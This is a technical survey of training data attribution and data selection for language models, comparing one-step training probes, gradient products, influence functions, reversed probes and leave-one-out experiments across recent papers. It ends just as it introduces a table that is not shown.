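Yu and colleagues read these four examples as a progression from simple narrative to facts, then to academic text, and finally to rare specialist knowledge. They acknowledge that the examples may not cover every aspect of the selected data. Four examples are also weak evidence for a progression, because any document at the top of one ranking is likely to rank lower in another. With a correlation of 0.413 and bell-shaped scores, the top document out of 80,000 would typically fall to about 3,000th place, whatever its subject. The protocol also probes only 20,000 sequences at later checkpoints, so some of the 80,000 ranks there may come from the predictor.

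Influence is different from quality as a human editor would judge it. The forklift page ranked second in influence at step 40,000, though the excerpt is rambling marketing copy that mentions throwing training "against a wall and hoping something sticks".

### Movement towards the final parameters

Any reference set favours some kinds of text over others, so Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, did without one. They measure whether a training step brings the model closer to the parameters it has at the end of the run. Writing θ_final for those parameters and Δ for the step:

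influence = ‖θ_final − θ‖² − ‖θ_final − (θ + Δ)‖² = 2Δ · (θ_final − θ) − ‖Δ‖²

The first term is positive when the step points towards the final parameters, and the second penalises long steps. To divide a batch's influence among its documents, Nishida and colleagues assume SGD and replace ‖Δ‖² with the inner product of the document's step and the whole batch's step, so the documents' scores add up to the batch's score. Because the formula includes θ_final, it can be used only to explain a finished run, not to choose data for one in progress.

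This measure would rank single-document steps in the same order as the probe if the reference loss had its minimum at θ_final and rose equally in every direction from there. Real losses are steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Distance weights movement in both equally, and Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly measure changes in what the model does.

The measurements cover 18 training runs. Six are for Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The other twelve are from PolyPythia, which repeats the training of the 160-million- and 410-million-parameter models with different starting parameters, different data orders, or both. Every run trained for 143,000 steps on the Pile.

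Public releases contain only occasional checkpoints, so Nishida and colleagues treated every document in an interval, usually 1,000 steps long, as if the model had trained on it at the start of that interval. They tested this shortcut on the smallest model by rerunning three intervals and saving a checkpoint at every step. The Spearman correlation between approximate and exact scores was 0.59 for the interval from step 1,000, 0.81 from step 10,000 and 0.95 from step 100,000, so the early results are the least certain.

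To compare kinds of text, Nishida and colleagues sampled 100 documents from each of 26 subject areas in every interval and examined the top and bottom 5% of scores. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, texts on science and computing made up much of the bottom 5% during the first half of training. Their share of the bottom 5% then fell, while that of books and literature rose. In the top 5%, the share of science and computing tended to grow. The researchers summarise this as a crossover from literature to STEM.

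The crossover does not occur in every model. Among the six Pythia sizes, models with 410 million parameters or more had similar patterns in the bottom 5%, but in the two smallest models the STEM share of the bottom 5% rose towards the end of training. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models go through the same phases more slowly. They found no trend in the top 5% common to all six sizes. Repeated runs gave broadly similar results, except for one PolyPythia run in which training had failed.

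The scores also depend on the choice of endpoint. When Nishida and colleagues replaced the final checkpoint with the one at step 140,000, the scores hardly changed. With step 120,000 as the endpoint, the average Spearman correlation with the original scores was 0.57, and with step 30,000 it was −0.55. The formula accounts for part of this reversal, because four of the five intervals they averaged come after step 30,000, where moving towards the endpoint means moving backwards along the run. Still, a score describes progress towards the point where this run stopped, and a longer run might rank the same documents differently.

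Both this team and Yu and colleagues found that the most influential texts change during training, with narrative text first and more specialised text later, but the timing differs too much for them to have observed the same transition. The whole MATES run used about 26 billion tokens, which a Pythia model processes in its first 12,500 steps. Step 40,000 in MATES, where the forklift page ranked second, corresponds to about step 10,000 in Pythia. That is well inside the first half of Pythia's training, when science and computing texts were still common in the bottom 5%.

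The early preference for narrative in MATES may also come from its reference set. Nishida and colleagues calculated gradient products, the first-order value of an SGD probe, for the same 1.4-billion-parameter model, using held-out text from four subject areas as reference sets. Science documents were strongly overrepresented among the highest scores early in training when the reference set was science, and STEM documents were overrepresented among the lowest scores when it was literature or hobbies. The crossover from literature to STEM did not appear consistently. A reference set made from novels could therefore favour narrative early in training even if narrative was not more useful to the model in general.

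The shares of harmful documents also differ sharply. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, at most 1% of documents moved the model away from its final parameters for most of the first 70,000 steps, rising to between 8% and 10% near the end. In MATES, more than half of the documents raised the reference loss. These figures are compatible because a step can point roughly towards the final parameters and still make the model worse at predicting a particular set of words. "Harmful" therefore means something different under each measure. The evidence that influence scores go out of date is fairly strong, since the effect appears under both definitions, but the evidence for a particular order of subjects is weak.

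### The same probe on multimodal data

*Efficient Data Selection for Multimodal Models via Incremental Optimization Utility* (Jing, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes One-Step-Train, a method that uses the same difference in loss to select data for fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model. The data were 351,157 mathematics problems presented as images, with step-by-step solutions written by another AI model. The reference set contained 100 problems.

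Jing and colleagues specify the probe more fully than Yu and colleagues do. It takes one step of plain SGD on one example with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, so there are no running averages to copy. The software keeps the original parameters in memory and restores them after each probe. To check that earlier probes did not affect later scores, Jing and colleagues plotted the scores in the order they computed them and found almost no trend and almost no correlation between consecutive scores.

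They also checked the probe against older measures of influence, using a linear model trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They compared influence functions with leave-one-out retraining for the 200 most influential examples, and the two agreed closely. They then compared the probe with influence functions by counting how many examples appeared near the top or bottom of both rankings, and the overlap was well above chance.

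This supports the probe only indirectly, because Jing and colleagues compared it with influence functions, not with retraining. Overlap above chance is also a weak standard, and a linear model is the easiest case for influence functions. The check therefore can't show that a probe of a language model predicts the effect of leaving a document out of training.

The size of the scores also raises doubt. One example that Jing and colleagues classify as bad, a problem with essential information missing, has a score of −0.0033. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the first-order formula needs a gradient product of about −33,000 to produce that score, so at least one of the two gradients must have a length above 180. For comparison, developers often limit gradients to a length of 1 during training. Jing and colleagues also ran the probes in bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant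 digits, so such a small step would leave most parameters unchanged. Rounding error may therefore account for part of the scores. The plot of the score distribution also reverses the formula's sign, placing the best examples on the negative side.

Jing and colleagues ran the probes on a model with 1 billion parameters and used the scores to select fine-tuning data for different, mostly larger models. On their own benchmark of 500 questions, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 69.3 when trained on the best 20% of the data and 60.5 when trained on all of it. However, it made about two and a half passes over the smaller set and only one over the full dataset. With a single pass over the best 20%, it scored 62.9. They drew the 100 reference problems from a held-out pool of 500, the same size as the benchmark. If that pool was the benchmark, they used a fifth of the test questions to choose the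 training data.

The results on four public benchmarks are a better guide because they include a random selection of the same size. For an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 63.5 before fine-tuning, training on all the data reduced the score to 60.1. Training on a random 20% reduced it to 62.7, and training on the best 20% by probe score raised it to 64.1. Much of the advantage over the full dataset therefore came from training on less data. Selecting by probe score added 1.4 points over random selection, and DEITA, a method that scores examples for complexity and quality without probes, came within 0.2 points of the probe-based selection.

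## Estimates compared with measurement: gradient products and reversed probes

Most methods that approximate the probe with less computation take a gradient for each document and compare it with the reference gradient. Others train on the reference set once and record how the loss changes on every document. Gradient products rank documents in much the same order as the measured effects of a single training step, but the agreement weakens as training continues, and it depends on the optimiser and on which checkpoints are used to compute the gradients.

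### Gradient products over checkpoints

TracIn, a method from Pruthi and colleagues (2020), adds up gradient products over a training run. For a run of N epochs, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, write it as

TracIn score of x = η₁(r₁ · g₁) + η₂(r₂ · g₂) + … + η_N(r_N · g_N)

Here g_i and r_i are the gradients of the document and the reference set at the checkpoint after epoch i, and η_i is the learning rate during that epoch. Each term is the first-order value of an SGD probe. The sum leaves out curvature and the way later steps shrink or enlarge an earlier effect. With only the last checkpoint, it reduces to the plain gradient product, which attribution papers often call Grad-Dot.

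Pruthi and colleagues used TracIn to find mislabelled training examples. Using it to select data is circular, because the checkpoints depend on the training data, which the researcher has yet to choose. Xia and colleagues get around this with a warm-up run. They fine-tune the model on a random 5% of the candidates for four epochs and compute all gradients at the resulting checkpoints. Their candidates are about 270,000 instruction examples, each a request with a suitable response.

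LESS also replaces the document's gradient with the update that Adam would make from it, using the running averages saved during the warm-up. It then divides the dot product by the norms of both vectors to get their cosine similarity. Xia and colleagues added this division because an example's gradient is averaged over its tokens and tends to have a smaller norm when the response is long. Without the division, the scores favoured short responses, and models trained on that selection did markedly worse.

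The cosine removes this bias, but it also discards information about the size of an effect. In the worked example from the theory section, the gradient product is twice as large for document A as for document B, but the cosine similarity is 0.71 for both.

To save memory, Xia and colleagues train with LoRA, which freezes the model's own parameters and trains small added matrices. LESS therefore estimates the effect of a training step that updates only those matrices, whereas a pretraining step updates every parameter. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the LoRA gradient has less than 2% as many entries as the model has parameters. Xia and colleagues compress this gradient to 8,192 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix of ones and minus ones, which roughly preserves inner products.

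### Random projections and curvature

DsDm, the selection method of Engstrom and colleagues, aims to predict the result of a whole training run. It models the target loss of a model trained on a set S as a sum of fixed contributions:

predicted loss(S) = sum of w_x over all x in S

The best set of k documents is then the k with the lowest w_x. Because each contribution is fixed, the prediction cannot account for redundancy. Two copies of the page on tide mills would each receive full credit, even if the model learned nothing from the second.

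Fitting the contributions directly would require training many models on different subsets, so Engstrom and colleagues estimate them with TRAK. This method treats the model's output as a linear function of its parameters and applies a standard formula for removing one example from a linear classifier. It also compresses the gradients with a random projection, as LESS does. For a single trained model, Wei and colleagues show that the score is, up to sign,

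(error on x) · φ_R · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_x

where φ_x and φ_R are the compressed gradients of the model's output for the document and the reference example, and Φ stacks the compressed gradients of all training examples. The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian, so TRAK is an influence function calculated in a much smaller space.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the error from each of TRAK's approximations, for models with fewer parameters than training examples. The removal formula adds almost no error. Treating the model as linear adds substantial error, although the scores still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. The projection can also add significant error, and with too few projections TRAK may fail to identify influential examples at all.

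Other influence function methods handle the inverse Hessian differently. Conjugate gradient and LiSSA iteratively approximate its product with a gradient. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and factorises its curvature into smaller matrices. DataInf also works layer by layer, but it swaps the order of averaging and inversion so that the calculation takes little compute. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) projects gradients into fewer dimensions, which reduces scoring to a search for similar vectors, but it still requires a gradient for every training document. None of these methods includes the optimiser state of an actual training step, so in that respect they are further from the probe than LESS is.

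Engstrom and colleagues tested DsDm's ranking by training language models with 125 million parameters on its selections. All models trained on the same number of tokens, and performance on the target tasks fell as the selection grew to include lower-ranked text. For SQuAD, a reading comprehension task, the lowest-ranked text produced a worse model than randomly chosen text, so the ranking was informative at both ends. The experiment tested large sets over a full run, so the individual scores could still be quite inaccurate.

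### Agreement with a single training step

*On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* provides the most direct check of the gradient product, scoring the same examples with a gradient product and with an actual step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.00002. The reference set was 100 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and the training examples came from four sources, including 25,000 sequences of pretraining text. The table gives Spearman correlations with the one-step measurement for Pythia with 1 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion.

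| Training examples | Gradient product, Pythia | Gradient product, Llama | In-context score, Pythia | In-context score, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instructions | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Questions | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Pretraining text | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The gradient product does reasonably well everywhere, but its results on pretraining text are the worst for Pythia and second worst for Llama. The measured score is the share of reference examples whose probability rose after the step, regardless of how much it rose. Oracle data influence uses the average loss, so its correlation with the gradient product could be higher or lower than these figures. With 100 reference examples, the share can take only 101 values, and the resulting ties may account for some of the disagreement.

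In-context probing requires neither gradients nor training. The researcher puts the training example in the prompt, before a reference question, and checks whether the correct answer becomes more probable. The idea comes from theoretical work showing that a simplified attention layer processes examples in a prompt much as if it had taken a gradient step on them. As the table shows, the in-context score agrees moderately with one-step training when the training and reference examples are both instructions. For pretraining text the correlation is close to zero, so in-context probing is a poor substitute for a one-step training probe there. It can still be useful for choosing instruction data. Models fine-tuned on examples with in-context scores above 0.85 won 62.3% of comparisons in an instruction-following evaluation, compared with 63.0% when gradient products were used with the same cut-off.

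### Further training with and without an example

Wei and colleagues compared the estimators with measurements over longer stretches of training. They took a finished model, trained it further with one example removed and recorded the change in loss on test examples. To remove the example, they subtracted its loss, divided by the size of the dataset, from the loss of every batch. Over an epoch, this roughly cancels the example's usual weight, whichever batch it falls in.

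They repeated each run with 100 random data orders and averaged the results. Using a run on the full dataset to control for the extra training left a bias that varied from epoch to epoch on two of the datasets. In the main comparison, they therefore subtracted the average result over all the left-out examples instead.

| Dataset | Task | Model | Examples left out | Maximum further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
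| Concrete | Predict the strength of concrete | Small network | 100 | 500 epochs |
| Energy | Predict energy efficiency | Small network | 100 | 500 epochs |
| FICO | Classify credit records | Small network | 100 | 200 epochs |
| Folktables | Predict whether income exceeds $50,000 | Small network | 100 | 25 epochs |
| CIFAR-10 | Classify images | ResNet-9 | 50 | 10 epochs |
| SST-2 | Classify sentiment in text | BERT | 50 | 1 epoch |

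Wei and colleagues plotted the cosine similarity between the estimated and measured scores against the amount of further training. The gradient product's similarity started among the highest of all the methods and then declined, at a rate that varied between datasets. DataInf behaved in the same way. Its curvature correction evidently did little, since its scores typically had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the gradient products.

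Conjugate gradient and LiSSA held steady or improved with further training but never reached the peak of the first-order methods. EK-FAC matched or beat LiSSA on Folktables, CIFAR-10 and SST-2 and did worse on the other three datasets. TRAK gave poor estimates throughout, although Wei and colleagues could use only one trained model, whereas TRAK normally averages over several.

The theory predicts this contrast between estimates of the next step and estimates of the eventual optimum. Wei and colleagues also found that estimates from conjugate gradient and LiSSA matched the results of further training more closely when they increased the damping, which makes an influence function more like a gradient product.

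Whether influence functions stay steady may depend on the optimiser. Most of the main experiments used SGD. When Wei and colleagues switched to Adam for the four tabular datasets, the broad pattern remained, but influence functions also peaked and declined on Concrete and Energy. On Folktables, the first-order methods peaked after a few epochs instead of at the start.

The results for text are the weakest. On SST-2, almost all the measured scores were close to zero, and the same two training examples, one of them the phrase "a fresh infusion", had the most influence on nearly every test example. The estimators agreed much less with measurement on SST-2 and CIFAR-10 than on the tabular data, and Wei and colleagues concede that the methods may not resemble further training at all on these two datasets. Their main finding therefore rests on small networks and tabular data, and SST-2 is a fine-tuning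 task rather than a pretraining one.

Averaging over data orders improved agreement on every dataset, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 orders. Gradient formulas therefore seem to estimate an average effect better than the outcome of any single run. Wei and colleagues found almost no relation between the formulas' estimates and the results of retraining from scratch, which they tested on the Concrete and Energy datasets.

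### Errors from the optimiser and the length of the run

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined errors in estimates that trace a document's effect to the end of training. They compared the estimates with the change in loss measured by trajectory-specific leave-one-out, which drops an example from a single step. They attribute the error to a formula that doesn't match the training procedure, the first-order approximation, and a small amount of numerical noise, such as rounding.

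The main mismatch was the optimiser, because existing formulas assume SGD and omit how removing an example changes AdamW's running averages. Deng and colleagues derived a formula, AdamW-influence, that tracks how a small change in the batch gradient affects both running averages and the parameters. The table shows the Spearman correlation of each formula with the measured effects, at the highest and lowest learning rates tested.

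| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining on WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning on Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
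| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula nearly doubles the correlation for both language models. Lower learning rates also help, because smaller steps make the first-order approximation more accurate. Even GPT-2's highest learning rate was only a tenth of the constant rate in MATES, so long-range estimates could be considerably worse in ordinary pretraining.

Errors also accumulate with each step between the removal and the end of the run. On the handwritten digits, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when very few steps remained, even at the highest learning rate, so Deng and colleagues consider short-range estimates reliable. This is encouraging for replacing a probe with a formula, but a probe trains on one example alone, which changes the step much more than removing that example from a batch. A probe therefore depends more on the curvature that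 a first-order formula ignores.

The range at which estimates are most accurate may not be the most useful one for choosing data. Deng and colleagues selected training examples from the handwritten digits by their estimated effect 2, 5, 10 or 25 steps later. The best choice was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds error, and lower learning rates make it possible to look further. They didn't test selection by immediate effect, so the comparison doesn't show whether a one-step score would have selected worse data.

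### Tracing facts to known sources

Another way to check attribution methods is to teach a model facts that it could have learned only from particular documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented functions, each of which returned a constant. They then queried the model about a function and counted how many of the N documents about it were among the N that the attribution method ranked highest.

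With one document per function, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 documents per function, TRAK's share fell below 10% and EK-FAC's fell to 45%. The other gradient-based methods, including TracIn and the plain gradient product, stayed below 35% throughout. BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, did well because the function names were distinctive. When the researchers added irrelevant documents worded like the queries, TRAK found almost none of the right ones.

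The loss caused much of the problem. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the usual loss equals (1 − p) times the gradient of −log(p/(1 − p)), the negative log-odds. Once the model has learned a fact from a document, p is near 1 for the document's key token, so that token contributes almost nothing and the gradients of irrelevant tokens dominate. In one setting with 50 documents per function, the plain gradient product found 1% of the right documents. Using the log-odds raised this to 35%, and also restricting each document's score to its ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100%.

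This correction helps find where a fact came from, but it makes the estimate less like a probe. A training step on text that the model already predicts well changes the model very little, and the factor (1 − p) correctly accounts for this. Low recall on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a gradient product inaccurately estimates the effect of the next training step.

### Dependence on the warm-up run

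The choice of warm-up data can also change the scores. In *Let the Target Select for Itself*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran LESS six times with different warm-up data but the same candidates, target examples and scoring rule. Between pairs of runs, the overlap in the 500 highest-ranked examples ranged from 7.0% to 67.4%, with a median of 42.4%. Rank correlations over the full pool ranged from 0.100 to 0.843, with a median of 0.552.

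The differences affected the models trained on the selections, whose scores on TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering task, ranged from 57.35 to 62.57. A model trained on the full pool scored 62.25. Depending on the warm-up, LESS could therefore appear slightly better or clearly worse than training on all the data, and a single run does not show which result to expect.

Probe scores also change between checkpoints, as the MATES measurements showed. But a probe starts from the checkpoint where training will continue, whereas the final training run in LESS never passes through the warm-up checkpoints. TACS, proposed by Yang and colleagues, warms up the model on the target examples instead of the candidates. It scores each candidate by how much its loss falls during this warm-up, as a fraction of its loss at the first saved checkpoint. The scores therefore do not depend on a sample of candidates,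 but they still depend on the target examples and on how long the model trains on them.

### Reversed probes

TACS relies on a symmetry in the gradient product, which has the same value whichever of the two gradients comes first. To first order, under SGD,

L(R, θ) − L(R, θ − ηg) ≈ η · (r · g) ≈ L(x, θ) − L(x, θ − ηr)

The left side is an ordinary probe. The right side is a reversed probe, which trains on the reference set and measures the loss on the document. One reversed probe can score an entire pool because the same two models, from before and after training on the reference set, provide the losses for every document. This requires no gradients for individual documents.

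Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, turned this into a selection method for fine-tuning. They first train the model on 4,096 examples chosen at random from a pool of 36,864. After each of four epochs, they train a copy on 1,024 target examples and record the change in loss on each remaining example in the pool. An example's score is its average change over the four epochs. Scores vary more for short examples, so they divide the pool into ten groups by length and select equal numbers of the highest-scoring examples from each.

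In experiments on instruction tuning and on labelling names in text, ToV reached a lower test loss than LESS and other baselines in most cases. The instruction experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and averaged ten runs, each with new samples of the data. For the main results, ToV chose only half of each training set. Jain and colleagues drew the other half at random from the initial 4,096 examples to add diversity, so the gains don't come from the scores alone.

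ToV also departs from the derivation above by taking 64 steps on the target examples instead of one, since it passes over them once in batches of 16. One of its three scoring rules ranks examples by the absolute change in loss, so it can select text whose loss rose after training on the target. According to the symmetry argument, training on such text should raise the target loss.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, use a reversed probe to trace a generated sentence back to its training data. They update one copy of the trained model for ten steps to lower its loss on the sentence, and another for ten steps to raise it. A document's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

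Berdoz and colleagues modify the SGD steps by dividing each entry of the gradient by an average of squared gradients over the training data, which approximates the curvature. To first order, the score is therefore closer to an influence function than to a probe.

Berdoz and colleagues evaluated the ranking by taking one gradient step on the top documents together and measuring the relative change in the sentence's probability. For a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, the top three documents changed it by 101%, compared with 91% for documents chosen by BM25 and 4% for random ones. When the ranking used only the copy that raised the loss, the change was 83%, and when it used only the copy that lowered the loss, 22.5%. They suggest that the two directions capture complementary information. Another possible reason is that equal and opposite steps cancel the second-order term in the loss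 change, which leaves a better estimate of the gradient product.

In a smaller check, retraining a model on literary texts without the method's top 20, 50 or 100 documents for each of four sentences raised the loss on those sentences more than removing documents chosen by other methods. This supports using the method to trace influence, but not to select data, because the absolute value doesn't show whether a document helped or harmed.

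### The difference between two models

Bayes' rule leads to nearly the same score without mentioning gradients. Suppose the aim is to choose a set of documents S so that a model which learns from S gives the reference examples R the highest probability, P(R | S). Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule gives

−log P(R | S) = −log P(S | R) + log P(S) − log P(R)

The last term is the same for every choice of S and can be dropped. The other two are hard to calculate exactly, because they average over all the models that the data might support. The practical shortcut is to use one model θ₀ that has not trained on R for P(S), and one model θ_R that has trained on R for P(S | R). If the documents are also treated as independent given the model, each probability becomes a product over documents, and its negative logarithm becomes a sum of losses. For documents of equal length, the best set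 then consists of those with the largest values of

L(x, θ₀) − L(x, θ_R)

This is the reversed probe, except that θ_R can be any distance from θ₀. *CoLoR-Filter* (2024), short for conditional loss reduction filtering, applies the score to pretraining, using two small models to select C4 text for models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Results kept improving as selection became stricter, until only one sequence in 64 was kept.

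A drawback of treating documents as independent is that a second copy of a document gets the same score as the first. The exact term P(S) would account for the duplication, since the first copy makes the second easy to predict. *CoLoR-Filter* likewise raises the question of whether its lack of an explicit diversity measure could be a disadvantage in broader settings.

Reducible loss, which Mindermann and colleagues proposed in 2022, is also a difference between two models' losses:

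reducible loss of x = L(x, θ_current) − L(x, θ_held-out)

Here θ_current is the model in training, and θ_held-out is a separate model trained on held-out data. The difference is large when the current model predicts x badly and the held-out model predicts it well. A garbled page scores low because both models predict it badly, and a page that the current model has already learned scores low because its loss has fallen. The scores therefore change throughout training. Both models in CoLoR-Filter are fixed, so each document gets a single score and keeps its place in the ranking even after the main model has learned it.

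The two models in reducible loss have also trained on different data, so part of the difference between their losses reflects what each has learned from its own data. If θ_held-out were a copy of the current model trained further on the held-out data, the score would be a reversed probe.

### When the symmetry fails

The symmetry is exact only for infinitely small SGD steps. With larger steps, the two directions have different curvature corrections. The correction to a probe grows with the square of the document's gradient, whereas a reversed probe subtracts ½η² · (r · H_x r), where H_x is the Hessian of the document's loss. Reversed probes measure every document's loss after the same parameter update, so a document with a large, noisy gradient does not cause its own overshoot, which may have happened in the MATES probes.

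Adam breaks the symmetry even for small steps if the copy keeps its stored momentum. In an ordinary probe, momentum does not affect the ranking. In a reversed probe, it contributes

ηβ · g · (m/√v)

which contains the document's gradient. Documents that resemble recent training data therefore score well whether or not they help with the reference task. In the worked example with η = 0.01, β = 0.9, v = (1, 1) and m = (−0.2, 0.2), an ordinary probe gives 0.0010 for A and 0.0005 for B to first order. A reversed probe gives −0.0008 for A and 0.0014 for B. Subtracting the change in each document's loss after a step with zero gradient would remove most of this distortion.

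An empty optimiser state removes the momentum but causes a different asymmetry, because Adam's first step uses only the signs of the gradient. An ordinary probe therefore scores A and B equally. A reversed probe ignores the size of the reference gradient and scores A at 0.01 and B at 0.005, which is closer to the SGD ranking in this case.

Training on the reference set for many steps changes what the score measures. Ignoring the documents' own curvature and treating the Hessian of the reference loss as constant, the fall in a document's loss after T steps of gradient descent is

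g · η[I + (I − ηH_R) + (I − ηH_R)² + … + (I − ηH_R)^(T−1)]r

This series is the same as the one that turned a probe into an influence function in the theory section, except that the Hessian of the reference loss replaces that of the training loss. The two Hessians are equal in the worked example, so B again overtakes A at the 17th step. By this approximation, the 64-step passes in ToV and the trained pair of models in CoLoR-Filter would fall between a probe and an influence function.

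Long training on a small reference set can also lead the model to memorise it, and the loss changes on other text then provide little information about the task. Yang and colleagues guard against this by splitting the target examples and checking whether what the model learns from one part carries over to the other. The best training length varied considerably between tasks, so a fixed number of steps is unlikely to suit every reference set.

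## Retraining and injection experiments: whether the effect is detectable and lasts

A probe measures how a document affects the model's next training step, but people choosing pretraining data want a better finished model. In experiments on small networks, one example's effect on the finished model depends so heavily on the random seed that scores from two runs barely agree. Researchers can measure such small effects precisely by fixing every random choice in training, but the results then apply only to that run.

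### Leave-one-out scores from different runs

Researchers often judge attribution methods that need less compute by how well they match leave-one-out retraining. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) tested whether leave-one-out scores stay consistent when the training setup changes. They trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 handwritten digits, all zeros and ones, and another on about 800 handwritten letters, all As and Bs. For each of 200 test images, they scored every training image by retraining without it from the same starting parameters. They then changed the starting parameters, the data order or the batch size and scored all the training images again.

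| Difference between runs | Spearman, digits | Spearman, letters | Overlap in top tenth, digits | Overlap in top tenth, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.037 | 0.004 | 18.8% | 11.6% |
| Data order | 0.046 | 0.005 | 16.6% | 10.3% |
| Batch size | 0.116 | 0.016 | 27.4% | 13.2% |

Two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of their top tenth, so the results for letters are close to chance.

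Averaging scores over 20 models raised the Spearman correlation between two separate sets of models only from 0.050 to 0.130 for digits and left it at zero for letters. This is unsurprising if the agreement between single runs is as low as it appears. When scores from two runs have a Pearson correlation of r, averages over k runs should correlate at about kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). For letters r was 0.004, so a correlation of 0.5 would take about 250 runs in each set.

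These datasets are a hard case for leave-one-out retraining. The networks classified at least 95% of the images correctly, and removing one image of a zero from hundreds of similar images can hardly change what a network learns. Pretraining documents are more varied, but a corpus contains millions of them.

Gradient formulas were much more stable. The plain gradient product had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 for digits and 0.91 for letters between runs with different starting parameters. But a stable score isn't necessarily accurate, since a score that didn't depend on the model would be perfectly stable. When Karthikeyan and Søgaard planted mislabelled letters with a hidden trigger in the training data, the gradient product failed to identify them even when averaged over 20 models.

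They conclude that influence has no fixed value for a pair of examples and must be defined relative to the model's current state. Their corrected definition is the test loss before one training step minus the test loss after it, starting from the current parameters. This is a probe whose reference set is a single test example.

### Effects smaller than the noise

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, compared each training example's effect with the noise in that effect. They used 150 training images of handwritten digits and, separately, 500 photographs from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they trained ten models with it and ten without it, and measured test losses at the last five checkpoints of each run. For each pair of training and test images, they then used a t-test to calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing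 an average difference in loss at least as large as the one observed if the training image had no effect.

When the starting parameters varied, the average p-value was 0.33 for digits and 0.69 for photographs. When only the composition of the batches varied, it was 0.025 for digits and 0.49 for photographs. Results were noisier for larger models, and with varying batches the average p-value for digits rose from 0.025 in a two-layer network to 0.37 in a three-layer network and 0.79 in a vision transformer. A small share of image pairs had consistent effects in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on attribution only for such pairs.

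Their test probably overstates the noise. If no image had any effect, p-values from a well-calibrated test would average 0.5, but several of these averages are higher. This is probably because they used each starting point for training both with and without the image. Part of the variation between starting points then cancels in the average difference, but the variance formula still includes that part because it uses comparisons between all pairs of runs. A paired test might have detected more effects.

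### Influence as a hypothesis test

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines influence in a way that accounts for the noise. Suppose someone trains a model with or without a set of documents S and reveals only its test loss. The influence of S is how reliably an observer could tell from that loss whether S was included. An observer who wants fewer false alarms will miss more real removals, so the paper measures influence as a curve that gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate.

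For a training run made of many similar steps, Panda and colleagues argue that this curve approaches the one for two bell curves of equal width whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. The single number μ then describes the influence of S, and its sign gives the direction. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an observer who sees one run would detect the removal about 91% of the time if μ is 3, 26% if μ is 1 and 6% if μ is 0.1.

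The framework also distinguishes between documents whose removal has the same average effect but varies differently across runs. For example, removing one document might always raise accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and does nothing in the rest. Someone who trains once should remove the first document, and someone who trains many models and keeps the best should remove the second. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, likewise find training examples that drastically change the spread of outcomes without necessarily changing the mean.

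Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so Panda and colleagues estimate it from one. At many checkpoints, they compute the gradient product of the test example with a random batch, once with S included and once without. They subtract the corresponding values from a second model to reduce the correlation between checkpoints, then calculate how well a threshold separates the values with S from those without it.

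To test the estimate, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on instructions that included 50 examples written to portray Joe Biden negatively. The top 20% of the estimate's ranking contained more than 60% of these examples, compared with 44% for LESS. Across three training seeds, the coefficient of variation of its scores was 64% lower than that of LESS.

These results support using the method to find planted text, but not to measure μ. μ is defined in terms of the outcomes of separate runs, whereas the estimator compares gradient products within one run. The experiment did not compare the estimates with retraining. The estimator also keeps the largest value of μ over all thresholds, which can make sampling noise look like influence.

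### How many runs a small effect needs

The number of runs needed to detect a document's effect grows with the square of the noise relative to the effect. Suppose a researcher trains n models with the document and n without it, and the final reference loss varies between runs with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To detect a true effect of δ in four experiments out of five at the usual 5% significance level, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

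n ≈ 16 · (σ/δ)²

The table assumes a σ of 0.002, a round number chosen for illustration.

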